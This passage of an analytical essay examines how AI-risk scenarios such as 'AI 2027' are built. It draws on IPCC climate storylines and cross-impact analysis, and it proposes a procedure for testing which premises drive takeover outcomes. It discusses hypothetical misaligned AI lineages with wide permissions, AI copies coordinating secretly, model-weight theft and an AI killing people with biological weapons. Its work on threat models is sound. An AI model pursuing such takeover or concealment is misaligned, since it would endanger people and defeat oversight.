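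Kokotajlo's favourite example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. He told Lawfare that Japanese officers played out their plan in advance, and in one game the officer playing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The game showed that the plan depended on surprise, but the planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and won the battle in much the same way.

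This is a good story about war games, but it's one case, picked because the game turned out to be right. We'd also need to know how often war games produce false alarms.

The small number of exercises is also a problem. Even if the 25 or so behind *AI 2027* were a random sample of all the ways such an exercise could go, an outcome that never appeared in them could still occur in as many as 11% of exercises (at the usual 95% confidence level). Running more exercises would not test a premise that the organisers put in the briefing. If every exercise begins with one leading lab whose AI copies share a memory, none can show what would happen with several leading labs or with copies that don't share a memory.

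### How climate researchers combine stories with models

Climate researchers have combined stories with models for decades. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published emissions scenarios built around four storylines. Several teams used their own models to turn each storyline into numbers.

The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* says that storylines helped the team keep its assumptions consistent, made the scenarios easier to explain, and guided later researchers who needed assumptions that the original numbers didn't cover. The IPCC refused to name a best guess, and it chose an even number of storylines so that nobody would take the middle one as the most likely.

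Did the storylines turn out to be consistent? Schweizer checked them with a method called cross-impact balance analysis. It works roughly like this:

1. List the factors and the possible states of each, such as high or low population growth.
2. For each pair of factors, have experts score how strongly a state of one promotes or discourages each state of the other.
3. Take a complete scenario and add up the scores that each state receives from all the other factors.
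4. Call the scenario consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total.

An AI scenario might combine close competition, thorough review and wide permissions. Experts might say that close competition pushes towards light review with a score of 2, while wide permissions push towards thorough review with a score of 1. Light review has the higher total, so the scenario is inconsistent, and we'd expect companies to start cutting back on review. Ordinary morphological analysis would keep this scenario because it only removes impossible pairs of states, and each pair here could occur together.

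The IPCC had described its scenarios as equally plausible, but Schweizer found that they varied in consistency. Some described self-reinforcing trends, while others looked more like transitions that would soon give way to something else. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012) adds that the set underrepresented one type of highly carbon-intensive future. In Schweizer's analysis, such futures were perfectly consistent and remained so when the expert scores changed. Actual emissions had also been growing at the top of the IPCC's range at the time.

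This is probably the best evidence that skilled people writing stories by intuition can leave out an important kind of future. But a consistent scenario isn't necessarily likely, and the scores are still expert judgements. A check like this on AI scenarios would take little work because it doesn't require a model of how a takeover happens. Without such a model, though, it couldn't show which scenarios end in catastrophe.

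The next generation of climate scenarios reversed the process. According to the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), researchers began with several levels of radiative forcing, a measure of how much extra energy the atmosphere traps. Climate modellers worked out how each level would affect the climate, while other teams looked for social and economic futures that could produce that level. The work on society led to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines with matching figures for factors such as population and economic growth. Researchers can combine a storyline with different climate policies to see which levels of forcing it can reach.

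The advantage of this design is that it doesn't tie each outcome to a single storyline. Several societies can reach the same level of forcing, and one society can reach different levels depending on its policies. AI scenarios usually combine a kind of world with a result, so readers remember "the race ending" as both.

The design would be hard to copy exactly. Climate researchers can split the work because forcing is a single, measurable quantity that connects what people do to what the climate does. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI. The share of important decisions that AIs make without review might be a candidate, but we could learn little from it about whether the AIs are secretly working together.

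### A procedure that uses both

Nobody appears to have put an AI scenario through a complete process of this kind. The Centre for Future Generations did part of this with its list of combinations, but it had no model to calculate how each one would end. The steps below are a proposal, using the six-premise takeover model as an example.

1. **Write the story.** Include dates, numbers and motives, and keep asking what happens next. This is the best way to discover missing factors, as the verification example showed. Run a tabletop exercise if possible, and vary the briefing between games.
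2. **Extract the premises.** Go through the story event by event and write down what each one needs. Somebody other than the writer should do this, and should pay special attention to whatever seems normal, because people who look for causes tend to change only what's unusual.
3. **Fix the conclusions.** Before running anything, state separately whether a catastrophe happens, by which route, when, and which policy would help.
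4. **Vary the premises.** Run all the combinations through a simple model, then repeat with rules written by people who disagree. Include common causes, such as how careless companies are, as factors. If there's no model yet, a cross-impact check can at least find combinations that wouldn't last.
5. **Find the boxes.** Search for small sets of conditions that pick out most of the bad outcomes. The original takeover model has one box for takeover (a misaligned single lineage with wide permissions) and another for gradual loss of control (several lineages with wide permissions and fast adoption).
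6. **Write one story per box.** A few pages each would do. Add a story from a run that ends well, such as one in the takeover box where both safeguards are in place. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, found that the number of scenarios people generate affects how probable they think the main one is, so a set of stories may weaken the pull of any single one. If a story refuses to make sense, the model is probably missing something, and the analyst should go back to the second step.
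7. **Label every detail.** A detail is *tested* if somebody varied it and recorded the effect. It is *assumed* if a conclusion may depend on it but nobody has varied it. It is *decorative* if changing it would leave all the stated conclusions alone.

For *AI 2027*, some of the labels might look like this:

| Detail | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage does all the important work | Tested | With several lineages, the takeover becomes a gradual loss of control |
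| Agent-4's copies act as one agent | Assumed | Every version of the takeover model builds this in |
| OpenBrain spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring | Assumed | More monitoring might expose Agent-4, and the model has no factor for it |
| The thieves copy about 4% of the model file from each of 25 servers | Decorative | Taking 2% from each of 50 servers would have the same effect |

The label "decorative" is best used sparingly, because it's hard to show that a detail doesn't matter. Whether the label fits also depends on the conclusion being tested. In the race ending, the AI kills people with biological weapons. That choice of weapon is decorative if the only question is whether humanity survives, but it's an untested assumption for a government deciding whether to spend money on vaccines or on securing data centres.
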